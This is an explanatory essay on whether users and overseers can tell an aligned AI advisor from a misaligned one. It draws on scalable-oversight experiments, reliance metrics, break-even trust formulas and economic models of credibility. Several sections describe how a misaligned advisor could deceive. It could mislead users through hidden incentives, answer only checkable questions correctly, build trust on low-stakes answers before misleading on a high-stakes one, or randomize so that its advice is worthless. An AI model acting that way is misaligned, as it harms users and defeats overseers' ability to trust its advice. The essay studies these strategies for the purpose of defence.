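# Can people tell whether a stronger AI advisor is helping or misleading them?

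## Advisors whose aims the user cannot see

People take advice on money, health, law and code from AI systems that know more about the question than they do. They often cannot check the answer, and they cannot directly see what the system's makers trained it to achieve or who pays for its recommendations. Chess gives a simple case. Suppose a program far stronger than any human recommends a move to a club player on every turn. Its builders may have designed it to help the player win or to make the player lose, and the player does not know which. On move eighteen it recommends giving up a knight for a pawn. The player looks three moves ahead and sees neither a gain nor an immediate disaster. The program may have found a forced win twelve moves later, or a forced loss, and its recommendation would look the same in either case. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*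 (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed building both kinds of program so that people could practise dealing with them.

The program here is the *advisor*, which knows more about the task and makes recommendations. The player is the *user*, who decides and bears the result. The *skill gap* is the difference in their ability at that task. It makes the advice worth having but also hard to check. An *aligned* advisor wants the user to do well by the user's own standard. A *misaligned* advisor pursues an aim that conflicts with the user's. "Wants" refers to whatever result the system's training, instructions or funding push it towards, and doesn't imply an inner life.

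This use of "aligned" is narrower than the usual one. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, describes alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, and places it in a system's objectives more than in its capabilities. Likewise, an advisor that does its best for the user is aligned even if its advice is mediocre. A brilliant advisor working on commission may not be. But different people intend different things. A shopping assistant that steers customers towards the retailer's own brand does what the retailer intends, but is misaligned from the customer's point of view.

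### Misleading advice and honest error

Either kind of advisor can give bad advice. *Misleading advice* is advice that an advisor gives to bring about a worse choice. An honest error is bad advice from an advisor that was trying to give good advice.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inaccuracy from lying in plain statements of fact. A model is inaccurate if what it believes is false. It lies if it states something other than what it believes in order to make somebody accept the statement as true. To find out what a model believes, the researchers ask it about the same fact several times in neutral terms. They compare these answers with what it states in a situation that rewards a false answer. A model can therefore lie about a fact it has right, or honestly report one it has wrong. It can even say something true while lying, if its own belief is mistaken.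 Whether advice is wrong is thus a poor guide to whether the advisor meant to mislead.

An advisor can mislead without lying. Ren and colleagues deliberately count only false statements and exclude withheld truths, but a chatbot can mislead a user about an investment fund by stating only true facts about it and omitting the fees. The chess program that recommends a losing sacrifice also misleads without stating any facts.

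The user sees S but not B. A researcher can rerun the model under neutral conditions, but a user in the middle of a conversation has only the recommendation, the reasons given for it and sometimes, later, the result. None of these settles what the advisor was trying to do. A lost game, for example, doesn't show whether the program miscalculated or planned the loss. The reasons are of limited help because, as *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) stresses, an explanation can be plausible without describing how the model arrived at its answer. Even a grader with the answer key has to be cautious. The grading rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) class a wrong answer as ordinary error unless there is separate evidence of an attempt to mislead. A self-contradiction is not enough, since a typo or a mix-up of option labels can produce one.

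Honest mistakes and deliberately misleading advice can do the user the same harm, but they predict different patterns of error. Suppose the user can check one recommendation in five. An honest advisor's mistakes should appear among the checkable recommendations at about the same rate as among the rest, so finding none there is reassuring. The rates may differ somewhat, because questions that are hard for the user to check are often hard for the advisor too. A misaligned advisor that can tell which recommendations the user is able to check has a strong incentive to get those right, so finding no mistakes among them is very weak evidence that the other recommendations are sound.

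### When the user is an overseer

The chess player's problem also arises in training AI. Developers commonly train chatbots on human ratings. People score or compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the chatbot towards outputs that score well. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot do this, training will produce models that sound truthful but may not be.

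*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that would let a weaker judge evaluate the output of a more capable AI system. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of people without medical training seeking sound medical advice from a language model that has absorbed more research than any clinician, along with a good deal of debunked research. They may not consult clinicians or textbooks, and experts only grade the result at the end. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives a similar example from the board game Go, where we cannot judge a move by AlphaZero, a program that plays far above human level, unless we are roughly as strong as it is.

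Like the chess player, an overseer who rates an answer they could not have produced sees a recommendation and some reasons but not the aim behind them. A mistake loses the player a game, whereas the overseer's mistaken approval becomes part of what the system learns from. It is doubtful how far any of this has reached practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production, so the main evidence comes from experiments.

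Those experiments call the user the *judge*, and they mostly use one of three formats. In *consultancy*, the experimenters assign one advisor an answer to argue for, which is right in half the cases. The judge can question the advisor before deciding whether to believe it. In *open consultancy*, the advisor chooses which answer to argue for, but the judge still hears only that side. In *debate*, two advisors argue for opposing answers before a single judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's false claims because it is trying to win.

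Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so the judge has no reason to favour either answer in advance. This makes the design somewhat less realistic, because nobody deliberately deploys a model that does this. Open consultancy is closer to ordinary use, but a consultant that defends a wrong answer there has usually made an honest mistake, whereas one assigned a wrong answer is misleading the judge on instruction. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) make this explicit in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, where they obtain open consultancy by keeping only the runs in which the assigned answer matches the one the model gives when asked directly. Judges who accept a model's honest mistakes are a real danger in oversight, but their errors are weak evidence about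 deceit.

### Following advice, deciding well and detecting the aim

Studies of AI advice measure three outcomes, under a confusing variety of names.

One is how often people follow the advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define a person's reliance on an AI as

γ = Pr[a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H]

where a is the person's final choice, y^AI the AI's recommendation and y^H the answer the person would give alone. In words, it is the probability that people go with the AI when it disagrees with them. The condition matters, because when the two agree the final choice cannot reveal whether the person took the advice.

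Researchers can also measure how good the final decision is, which requires a task with a known best answer. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) uses such tasks, based on everyday choices. Each scenario offers four plausible options, one of them best and the others harmful to different degrees, and the researchers give the AI agent a hidden incentive to steer the user toward one of the harmful options.

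The remaining outcome is *detection*, meaning that the user correctly identifies that the advisor is steering them. Rejecting the advice does not count as detection, since people also reject advice because they think the advisor is incompetent or prefer their own answer. Much of the research on AI advice does not try to measure detection. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of "appropriate reliance", defined as telling correct AI advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. That definition does not include the advisor's aim. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, did ask participants about the advisor's aim. After five conversations with the same advisor, participants rated how likely it was that any wrong statements came from mistaken information and, separately,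 from an instruction to mislead.

An invented example shows how much the outcomes can differ. Four people answer the same 20 two-option questions, of which 15 are worth $1 each and 5 are worth $10 each. On their own, all four would get the same 12 right, nine worth $1 and three worth $10. Their advisor is misaligned and recommends the right answer on all the $1 questions but the wrong answer on all the $10 questions. It therefore disagrees with each person nine times and is right six of those times.

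| | Switches when the advisor disagrees | Right answers out of 20 | Winnings | Says the advisor is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without advice | – | 12 | $39 | – |
| Anna | 9 of 9 | 15 | $15 | No |
| Ben | 0 of 9 | 12 | $39 | Yes |
| Carla | 6 of 9 | 18 | $45 | No |
| David | 6 of 9 | 12 | $12 | Yes |

Anna follows all of the advisor's recommendations. Her accuracy rises but her winnings fall by more than half, so the advisor would appear to have helped her in a study that counted only right answers. Ben realizes that the advisor is misleading him, ignores it, and does exactly as well as he would have alone. Carla does best of the three. She happens to know the subjects on which the advisor wrongly contradicts her, so she keeps her own answers there, but she thinks those recommendations are honest mistakes.

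David identifies the advisor correctly but still does worse than anyone else, because he doubts the wrong recommendations. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) provides terms for what happens in his nine disagreements with the advisor. Three are correct AI reliance (he drops a wrong answer for a right one), three are incorrect self-reliance (he keeps a wrong answer against good advice) and three are over-reliance (he drops a right answer for a wrong one). He follows the advisor exactly as often as Carla does, so the difference between their results is what Guo and colleagues call *discrimination loss*, the loss from misjudging when the advisor is the better guide. They distinguish it from *reliance loss*, which comes from following the advisor too often or too seldom. They measure both in payoffs, because a count of errors treats a $1 mistake and a $10 mistake alike.

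### What to compare the figures with

Ben's final answers match the advisor's on 11 of the 20 questions, although he ignored its advice. Both are right on nine of those and wrong on two. A researcher who had only his final answers would record 55 percent agreement with a misaligned advisor, and might well mistake that for influence.

A comparison group that gets no advice guards against this. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes the calculation for studies that did not collect people's first answers. If 40 percent of the group without advice choose the option the AI would have recommended, and 70 percent of the advised group do, the advice raised the share by 30 percentage points out of a possible 60, so the acceptance rate is one half. The rate is calculated separately for correct and incorrect recommendations, because a single average could hide that a group accepts both equally often.

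Decision quality needs the same comparison with people who had no advice, and people's opinion of the advisor cannot replace it. Participants in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) judged AI advisors more convincing than human ones, but their donation decisions did not differ from those of people who had no advice. To make this comparison, Kenton and colleagues have the judge answer some questions alone. Bowman and colleagues also measure how the model scores alone. If a person scores 50 percent alone and the model scores 80, a pair that scores 70 has benefited from the advice, but the person would have scored higher by always following it.

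People who are unsure of an answer may also change it by chance on a second look, without being persuaded. Jones and colleagues estimate how often this happens with the formula (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's confidence in their first answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate ranges from zero for someone who is certain to 50 percent for someone with no idea. Jones and colleagues picked the final test question from those on which each participant was least confident, and the baseline there averaged 40 percent. If participants had switched to the advisor's answer 45 percent of the time, the advice would have had almost no effect. The same rate would show a very large effect among people who were 90 percent confident, because the formula predicts that only 5 percent of them would switch by chance. The formula is an assumption about how unsure people behave, which could be tested directly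 by having a group answer the same question twice without an advisor.

The baseline also depends on the format of the test. In consultancy, the consultant is assigned the right answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50 percent. In the open consultancies of Kenton and colleagues, the consultant chose which answer to argue for and picked the right one 71 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the type of question, so the same judge would score 71 to 88 percent.

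The baseline accuracy for detecting misaligned advisors depends on how common they are. If nine in ten advisors are aligned, a user who calls every advisor aligned is right 90 percent of the time but detects no misaligned ones. A useful report therefore includes both how often users flag a misaligned advisor and how often they mistakenly flag an aligned one. In the invented example, Ben and David might suspect every advisor they meet. To find out, a researcher would have to give them an aligned advisor and ask again.

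## When advice is worth following if the advisor may be misaligned

A user who cannot tell an aligned advisor from a misaligned one can still work out whether to follow it, much as one works out whether to take a bet. Suppose the advisor is aligned with probability p. Following an aligned advisor leaves the user better off by G than deciding alone, and following a misaligned one leaves the user worse off by L. On average, blind following changes the user's result by

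pG − (1 − p)L

which is positive when

p > L/(G + L)

The fraction on the right is the *break-even probability*. Suppose that following an aligned advisor's recommendation gains the user $300 on average, and following a misaligned advisor's loses the user $700. The break-even probability is then 700/1,000, or 70 percent. If the advisor is 80 percent likely to be aligned, the user gains an average of $100 per decision. At 60 percent, the user loses an average of $100 per decision, even though the advisor is more likely to be aligned than not.

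Both amounts are measured against what the user would get alone, so they depend on the user as much as on the advisor. An expert has little to gain from good advice and a lot to lose from bad advice, so needs a higher p than a beginner. An aligned advisor's honest errors also raise the break-even probability, because they lower G.

### Accepting some recommendations and rejecting others

Few people follow an advisor blindly. Suppose the user accepts a share a of the recommendations that come from aligned advisors and a share b of those that come from misaligned ones, and otherwise decides alone. The average change is now

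paG − (1 − p)bL

The table works this out for the same made-up amounts, $300 and $700.

| | Advisor 60% likely to be aligned | Advisor 95% likely to be aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores all advice | $0 | $0 |
| Follows all advice (a = b = 1) | −$100 | +$250 |
| Accepts half at random (a = b = 0.5) | −$50 | +$125 |
| Accepts 80% of good and 30% of bad advice | +$60 | +$217.50 |

A user who cannot tell good advice from bad follows both equally often, so a equals b. Following less of the advice then reduces the expected gain or loss but cannot turn one into the other, so this user should follow all advice above the break-even probability and none below it. For the user in the last row, who can tell the difference, the break-even probability falls to bL/(aG + bL), or about 47 percent. Like Carla in the earlier example, this user can benefit from a suspect advisor without deciding what its goals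 are. At 95 percent, however, the same user would do better to stop screening, because the good advice they turn down is worth more than the bad advice they avoid.

The formula makes screening look more dependable than it is. It treats b as a trait of the user, but b also depends on how well the advisor can disguise bad advice. Someone who rejects 70 percent of a clumsy advisor's bad recommendations may reject very few of a skilled one's. The formula also assumes that the bad advice the user follows is no more harmful than the bad advice the user catches. A misaligned advisor that knows where the user's judgment is weak has an incentive to put its most harmful recommendations there.

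### A prize behind one of N doors

Miller and colleagues give a case in which the user has no way to judge the advice. A prize is behind one of N doors. The advisor knows which one, and the user may open only one door. Without advice, the user wins with probability 1/N. If a misaligned advisor always names an empty door, a user who follows the advice wins exactly when the advisor is aligned, which happens with probability p. Following the advice therefore improves the user's chance of winning when p is greater than 1/N. The break-even formula gives the same threshold, since G = 1 − 1/N, L = 1/N, and G + L = 1. With ten doors, an advisor that is 80 percent likely to be misaligned still doubles the user's chance of winning, from 10 to 20 percent.

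If the probability p that the advisor is aligned is below 1/N, where N is the number of doors, a misaligned advisor that always names an empty door still gives the user useful information. For example, with two doors and a p of 20 percent, the user can open the door that the advisor did not name and will win 80 percent of the time.

To avoid this, the misaligned advisor has to name the prize door some of the time. Let q be the probability that it does so. The named door then hides the prize with probability p + (1 − p)q, and the advisor wants this to equal 1/N, which gives

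q = (1/N − p)/(1 − p)

Suppose the advisor is aligned with probability p, and a misaligned advisor names the winning door with probability q. With two doors and p at 20 percent, a misaligned advisor can make the advice useless by setting q to 37.5 percent. The named door then wins with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5, the same as the other door. With ten doors and p at 5 percent, q is about 5.3 percent, and the misaligned advisor otherwise names an empty door at random. Every door then has a 10 percent chance of hiding the prize, whatever the advisor says, so the user can learn nothing from the advice. This strategy fails when p is above 1/N, where N is the number of doors, because q would have to be negative. The aligned advisor's honest answers are then enough to make the named door a better bet than the others.

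*Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) proves a general form of this result. The advisor reports truthfully with a known probability and may otherwise report anything. If that probability is below a certain threshold, a misaligned advisor can make the advice worthless. When the world can be in N possible states, the threshold lies between 1/N and 1/2, depending on what the advisor knows. It is 1/N in the doors example, because the advisor knows which state is the true one. When there are only two states, such as a statement being true or false, the threshold is always 1/2. It can never be higher, because a misaligned advisor that is less likely than an aligned one cannot fully cancel out the aligned one's reports. So when the probability of a truthful report is above 1/2, the advice always has some value to a user who would benefit from any extra information, though the user may have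 to follow it only partway.

### Players with nothing left to lose

Suppose a chess player in a nearly hopeless position has a 2 percent chance of winning alone and a 30 percent chance with an aligned advisor's help. Aligned advice would raise the player's chance by 28 points (G), and misaligned advice could lower it by at most 2 (L). The break-even probability that the advisor is aligned is therefore 2/30, or about 7 percent. Above that, the player should follow the advice, even if the advisor is probably trying to make them lose. In an even game, where the player would win half the time alone and 99 percent of the time with aligned help, the break-even probability is about 51 percent. In general, if a misaligned advisor makes defeat certain, the break-even probability is the player's chance of winning alone divided by their chance with an aligned advisor.

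Miller and colleagues regard such positions as a nuisance for research, because a player who follows advice out of desperation shows nothing about how well people handle suspect advice. They suggest tracking the player's own estimate of the chance of winning and comparing it with whether the player takes the advice, or using games where the payoff can always get much worse, such as a version of Go in which players try to maximize their final score.

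That second suggestion shows that the argument may not hold outside games, because it assumes a limit on how much a person can lose. A chess player in a losing position can do no worse than lose the game, but an investor who has lost most of their savings can still go into debt, and a seriously ill patient who tries a suspect remedy can lose months of tolerable life. People who feel they have nothing to lose are often wrong, and then L is much larger than they think.

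### Yes-or-no decisions

Break-even probabilities as low as 7 or 10 percent come from situations in which the user would almost certainly fail alone. Many decisions are yes-or-no choices, and their break-even probability is much higher. Suppose an operation would help some patients and harm others. Let B be the total benefit of operating on everyone it would help, and H the total harm of operating on everyone it would harm. An aligned advisor recommends the operation for the first group, and a misaligned one recommends it for the second.

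If H is larger than B, a user without advice operates on nobody. An aligned advisor then adds B and a misaligned one costs H, so the break-even probability is H/(B + H). If B is larger, the user operates on everybody. An aligned advisor now saves the user H by sparing the patients who would be harmed, while a misaligned one costs B by withholding the operation from those it would help. The break-even probability is B/(B + H). Dworczak and Smolin combine the two cases into one expression:

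max(B, H)/(B + H)

This threshold is never below one half, so a user with only two options and no information of their own should ignore any advisor that is more likely than not to be working against them. This holds even when G is large and L is small, although the simple formula might suggest otherwise. If saying yes has a large upside and a small downside, the user would have said yes without the advice, so the advice adds little.

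### A false report that passes the check

Users can often check what an advisor tells them against some facts they already know. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies how much this protects them. The user, called the designer, decides which patients in a population get a risky treatment. The designer scores 1 for treating a patient who needs it, −1 for treating one who does not, and 0 for leaving a patient untreated.

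The designer knows from past data what share of patients need the treatment, but not which ones. To find out, the designer gives an AI another attribute of the patients, such as a heartbeat pattern, without knowing how it relates to the need for treatment. The AI reports how common the need is among patients with and without the attribute, and the designer treats each group if the report says at least half its patients need treatment. The designer already knows how many patients have the attribute and how many need treatment overall, and the report has to match both numbers. An aligned AI reports the truth, while a misaligned AI chooses the most damaging false report that passes this check.

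In their example, 40 percent of patients need treatment, and the attribute splits the population into groups of 40 and 60 percent. Suppose the smaller group consists of exactly the patients who need treatment. The possible outcomes for 100 patients are as follows.

| | Reported need in the group of 40 | Reported need in the group of 60 | Total in need, according to the report | Designer treats | Score per patient |
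|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | 40 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 40 | The 40 | +0.4 |
| Misaligned AI | 0 of 40 | 40 of 60 | 40 | The 60 | −0.6 |
| No advice | – | – | – | Nobody | 0 |

The false report passes because it gives the right total. It puts the share of the larger group who need treatment at two thirds, so the designer treats all 60 of those patients, though none of them needs treatment. The break-even probability is 0.6/(0.4 + 0.6), or 60 percent.

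The check doesn't help in this case. Without it, the worst a misaligned AI could do is have the designer treat all the patients who don't need treatment, and that happens here even with the check. But the check does help when fewer patients need treatment. Suppose only 30 in 100 need it and the attribute divides the patients into groups of 30 and 70. The AI cannot get the larger group treated, because at least 35 of its members would have to need treatment and the designer knows that only 30 patients do. The worst the AI can do is have the wrong 30 patients treated, for a score of −0.3, compared with −0.7 without the check.

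### Limiting the advisor's influence

Fudenberg and Liang's designer does not try to find out whether the AI is misaligned. Apart from the check, the designer's only protection is to choose how finely the attribute divides the patients. An AI that learns nothing about individual patients cannot single any out for help or harm. Each choice of attribute gives a worst case and a best case, and when 40 percent of patients need treatment, three of these pairs stand out. In the last column, the designer's weights on the worst and best cases are treated as the probabilities that the AI is misaligned or aligned, an interpretation Fudenberg and Liang suggest.

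| | What the attribute does | Worst case | Best case | Best choice when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust point | Singles out nobody | 0 | 0 | Below 1/2 |
| Hedge point | Singles out just under 20% of patients | −0.2 | +0.2 | Between 1/2 and 2/3 |
| Trust point | Singles out 40% of patients | −0.6 | +0.4 | Above 2/3 |

The hedge point lies just under 20 percent because of the check. If the attribute singles out 19 patients in 100, the AI can't make the other 81 look worth treating, since 41 of them would have to need treatment and only 40 of the 100 patients do. The AI can then influence treatment only for those 19. If the attribute singles out 20 or more, the AI can get the larger group treated instead, and the worst case suddenly becomes far worse.

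Hedging makes the AI useful at lower levels of trust. If p is 55 percent, the trust point gives an average score of 0.55 × 0.4 − 0.45 × 0.6 = −0.05 per patient, so a designer who had to choose between full trust and none would ignore the AI. The hedge point gives about +0.02. But with hedging, an aligned AI can help only half of the patients who need treatment.

When the need for treatment is rare, the designer can set the limit on the AI's harm anywhere. If 25 percent of patients need treatment and the AI receives only an attribute that marks out 1 percent of them, it can cause at most 1 percent to be mistreated, however misaligned or clever it is, and can help at most 1 percent. Since the potential benefit and harm shrink together, a designer who cares only about the average outcome should trust the AI fully if p is above one half and not at all if it is below. Limiting the AI to a small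 share of patients suits a designer who wants to be certain that the harm stays within bounds.

This protection weakens as the share of patients who need treatment approaches half, which is where the designer's own data give the least guidance and good advice would be most valuable. If half of all patients need treatment, an attribute that separates 1 percent of them from the other 99 percent lets the AI get either group treated. The hedge point lets the AI influence 30 percent of patients if 65 percent need treatment, but only 4 percent if 52 percent need it.

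### Fixing the number and restricting the information

The hedge point depends on a detail of the model. In a version of *Friend or Foe* dated June 2026, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) have the designer fix in advance how many patients in each group will be treated, so the AI chooses only which ones. If the designer fixes the number at 40 in 100, a misaligned AI can pick 40 patients who don't need treatment but can no longer get 60 such patients treated. The worst case improves from −0.6 to −0.4 while the best case stays at +0.4, so the break-even probability falls from 60 to 50 percent and there is no longer a hedge point. They show that the designer never does worse under this arrangement than by letting the AI's report determine how many patients to treat. The arrangement is also fairly easy to audit, since anyone can count treatments without understanding how the AI chose the patients.

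Fixing the number of treatments does not by itself lower the break-even probability below one half, because the possible harm still equals the possible benefit. Restricting what the AI can learn from its data can improve this ratio. In an example from the 2026 version, restated here for 180 patients, 80 would benefit from the treatment and the designer allows 30 treatments. The designer also limits the data so that the AI cannot identify any group in which fewer than a third of patients would benefit. At best, an aligned AI can use the data to choose 30 patients who would all benefit, for a score of +30. A misaligned AI has to choose its 30 from the other 150 patients, of whom 50 would benefit. About 10 of the 30 it chooses will therefore benefit anyway, for a score of 10 − 20 = −10.

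The break-even probability is now 10/(30 + 10), or 25 percent, so the designer should use this AI even if it is nearly three times as likely to be misaligned as aligned. This result depends on both restrictions. Without the fixed number, the AI could have all 150 remaining patients treated, for a score of −50, and the break-even probability would rise to 62.5 percent. With the fixed number but unrestricted data, the AI could find 30 patients who would all be harmed, and the break-even probability would be 50 percent.

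It is hard to know that the data have this property. The designer must be sure that no group the AI can pick out has a success rate below one third, even though the designer doesn't know how the data relate to success. Fudenberg and Liang assume that a designer can find or construct such data, and leave to future work how to establish the limits for real patient records. Unlike counting treatments, this approach is not something a hospital could adopt tomorrow.

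A user can also limit how far any single recommendation moves them. This is the main result of Dworczak and Smolin, who show that the best protection against the worst case is to take moderate reports at face value and treat extreme ones as if they were less extreme. They give the example of a doctor who has some evidence of their own about whether a patient is sick and also receives a probability from an AI. In their simplest version, where the two possible mistakes are equally costly, their formula gives these ranges:

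| Probability that the AI is aligned | Reports the doctor should take at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

A doctor who is 90 percent sure the AI is aligned should thus treat a report of "97 percent likely to be sick" as if it were 76 percent, and then combine that with their own evidence. This discount is needed because extreme reports influence the doctor most, so a misaligned AI would benefit from sending them, whereas an aligned AI seldom has evidence that strong. As a result, an aligned AI that really is 97 percent sure cannot convey its full confidence. Even at 99 percent trust, the AI's report alone is never conclusive. The exact ranges depend on how much the doctor and the AI each know, so they are not a rule for actual clinics.

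### How far the assumptions hold

In these models, a misaligned advisor aims for the worst possible result for the user. Fudenberg and Liang also assume that it knows exactly how the patients' attributes relate to their need for treatment. Few real advisors are like that. A financial chatbot that earns commission steers its customers toward a certain fund, but it isn't trying to ruin them. If the fund is mediocre but better than what a customer would have chosen alone, L is negative, and the customer should follow the advice whatever the value of p. Miller and colleagues give a chess example, an advisor whose only goal is for the opponent's queen to be captured at some point in the game. Much of its advice would probably be good.

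Herrmann (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, reaches a similar conclusion about delegating decisions to AI. Delegating a particular kind of task to a significantly misaligned AI can make sense if its greater accuracy or wider reach makes up for the misalignment, but trusting it with whatever problem comes up requires nearly perfect alignment. The break-even probabilities above are therefore too strict for an advisor with a known and limited bias. They suit a user who has no idea what a misaligned advisor might want, which is the reason Dworczak and Smolin give for assuming the worst. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment as an open question, so their results do not establish how much a designer should relax the limits for an AI whose aims only partly conflict with the designer's.

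The formulas also require numbers that users seldom have. In the chess experiment that Miller and colleagues propose, the experimenters tell the players what p is, but nobody can tell the user of a commercial chatbot. A rough guess at p can still be enough when the break-even probability is very low or very high. But if the break-even probability is 60 percent and the user thinks that p is somewhere between 40 and 90 percent, the user can't tell from the rule whether to follow the advice.

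Users often get their estimates of the stakes, G and L, from the advisor itself. A misaligned advisor can make the break-even probability look lower than it is by exaggerating what the user stands to gain. Users should get these estimates, and the facts they check the advice against, from sources other than the advisor. Fudenberg and Liang's check works only because the designer has reliable data on how many patients need treatment. If the AI had supplied that figure too, it could have chosen one that let a more harmful report through.

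Finally, the models cover a single decision, while people consult the same advisor repeatedly. Since p describes the advisor rather than each recommendation, gains and losses don't average out over many recommendations. With the $300 and $700 from the start of this section and an advisor that is 80 percent likely to be aligned, following one recommendation gains the user $100 on average. Following a hundred gives an 80 percent chance of gaining $30,000 and a 20 percent chance of losing $70,000. The user still gains on average, but anyone who can't afford to lose $70,000 should require a much higher p, or stop after the first few losses if they can recognize them.

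Repeated use also gives the user a chance to learn about the advisor, so it can be reasonable to follow one below the break-even probability while little is at stake. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models a user who mixes real tasks with tests that the AI cannot tell apart from them. According to Fudenberg and Liang's summary, a user who can run enough tests on an AI with imperfect memory does as well as if there were no alignment problem, because misaligned systems either slip up eventually or behave well to avoid being caught. Without such tests, a misaligned advisor can give good advice while the stakes are low, then mislead the user on a decision that matters.

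## How a misaligned advisor gains trust and why an aligned one is suspected

Users soon stop listening to an advisor whose recommendations keep failing, so a misaligned advisor often has a reason to give good advice first. An aligned advisor can lose the user's trust by giving its best advice, because that advice may look like sabotage or self-interest. Economists modelled both problems long before people could ask chatbots for advice.

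### Telling the truth until the stakes are high

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. The other party can't become credible by making promises, only by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information. This gives an enemy a reason to provide such information too. The enemy tells the truth while little is at stake, then "cashes in" on its reputation by lying when the lie will do enough damage.

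A simplified version has only two decisions. In each, the user picks one of two options, winning the stake if the choice is right and losing it if wrong. The first stake is $10 and the second is $1,000. The user thinks the advisor is 60 percent likely to be aligned and finds out after each decision which option was right. A misaligned advisor gains whatever the user loses.

| Misaligned advisor's plan | First decision | Second decision | Advisor's total |
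|---|---|---|---|
| Lie at once | User loses $10 | User ignores the advice and breaks even on average | +$10 |
| Tell the truth, then lie | User wins $10 | User loses $1,000 | +$990 |

A misaligned advisor gains more by waiting until the second decision to mislead the user if the second stake is more than twice the first. An aligned advisor also tells the truth on the first decision, so the user's $10 win is no evidence either way, and the probability that the advisor is aligned is still 60 percent. At that probability, following the second recommendation gains the user an average of $200.

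The danger is greater for a user who treats the first success as evidence. Suppose a wrong choice in the second decision would cost $4,000 instead of $1,000, which raises the break-even probability to 80 percent. A user who still puts the advisor at 60 percent will ignore it. A user who raises that to 90 percent after the first success will follow it, expecting to gain $500 on average, but will actually lose $1,000 on average.

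Things are harder for the misaligned advisor if the user starts out at 40 percent. If it always told the truth on the first decision, a user who understood this would stay at 40 percent and ignore the second recommendation. If it always lied, a truthful first answer would prove that an advisor was aligned, and telling the truth would have been well worth $10. So it does something in between. If it lies a third of the time, a truthful first answer raises the user's trust to

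0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3) = 50 percent

which is just enough to give the second recommendation a chance of being followed. Trust grows in this case only because some misaligned advisors give themselves away early.

Miller and colleagues describe a game in which good advice does show that the advisor is aligned. A user opens two doors, one after the other, and the advisor recommends a door each time. One door hides a large prize, say $100, another hides a small one, say $20, and the rest hide nothing. An aligned advisor recommends the $100 door first. A misaligned advisor has no reason to do the same, because it would be giving the user $100 for the chance to keep them from getting another $20. A user who finds the $100 behind the first door can therefore trust the second recommendation.

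Adding a trap that costs the user $1,000, but only if it is the second door opened, makes it worthwhile for the misaligned advisor to give away $100 first. The user can then no longer tell the two kinds of advisor apart. Good advice is thus evidence of alignment only to the extent that a misaligned advisor would have been unwilling to give it. A misaligned advisor loses almost nothing by correctly answering a thousand questions about recipes and train times, so those answers are weak evidence of what it will recommend when the user asks where to put their pension.

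### When honest advice looks biased

In Sobel's model, telling the truth never harms an aligned advisor's reputation. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) shows that it can when the user knows which way a misaligned advisor would lean. One of the paper's examples is an investor whose financial advisor may secretly be trying to get rid of surplus stock.

Suppose a stock is equally likely to rise or fall, and the advisor has private information that is right 75 percent of the time. The investor puts in more money when a rise seems more likely. The advisor is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and a misaligned advisor wants the investor to buy as much as possible. The investor later sees what the stock did, and then the same advisor reports on a second stock. Assume for now that an aligned advisor reports its information honestly. With these numbers, a misaligned advisor that cares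 equally about both sales will always predict a rise. The investor's beliefs are then as follows.

| First report | What the stock does | Probability that the advisor is aligned | Investor's belief in a rise if the advisor predicts one for the second stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fall" | Either | 100% | 75% |
| "Rise" | Rises | 43% | 57% |
| "Rise" | Falls | 20% | 53% |

An aligned advisor that predicts a rise loses trust even when it is right. When the stock goes up, an aligned advisor has a 75 percent chance of having predicted it, while a misaligned one is certain to have done so, so the investor's probability that the advisor is aligned drops from 50 to 43 percent. This matters to an advisor that only wants the investor to do well because, as the last column shows, its information about the second stock will have much less effect if the investor distrusts it.

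An aligned advisor with good news about the first stock therefore has a reason to predict a fall. This would harm the investor, who would put the chance of a rise at 25 percent when it is 75 percent given the advisor's information. By Morris's formulas, the advisor in this example still does better by being honest unless the second decision matters more than about twelve times as much as the first. Above that threshold, the investor cannot rely on an aligned advisor to report good news.

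Knowing this, the investor takes a prediction of a fall less seriously. Lying then does less damage to the first decision, and predicting a rise looks even worse. Both changes make lying more attractive. Morris proves that if the later decision is important enough, the first report contains no information. Wanting badly to prove that it is aligned can therefore leave an advisor with no way to do so. However, in the model, communication is certain to break down only when the current decision is relatively unimportant.

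Letting the user draw conclusions about the advisor also has benefits. A misaligned advisor may give less biased advice to protect its reputation, and the user may learn which kind of advisor they have. Morris calls these the discipline effect and the sorting effect, and weighs them against the loss of honest advice. Any of the three can outweigh the other two. If the first decision matters more than the second, an aligned advisor can be honest despite the risk to its reputation, and the user is better off overall.

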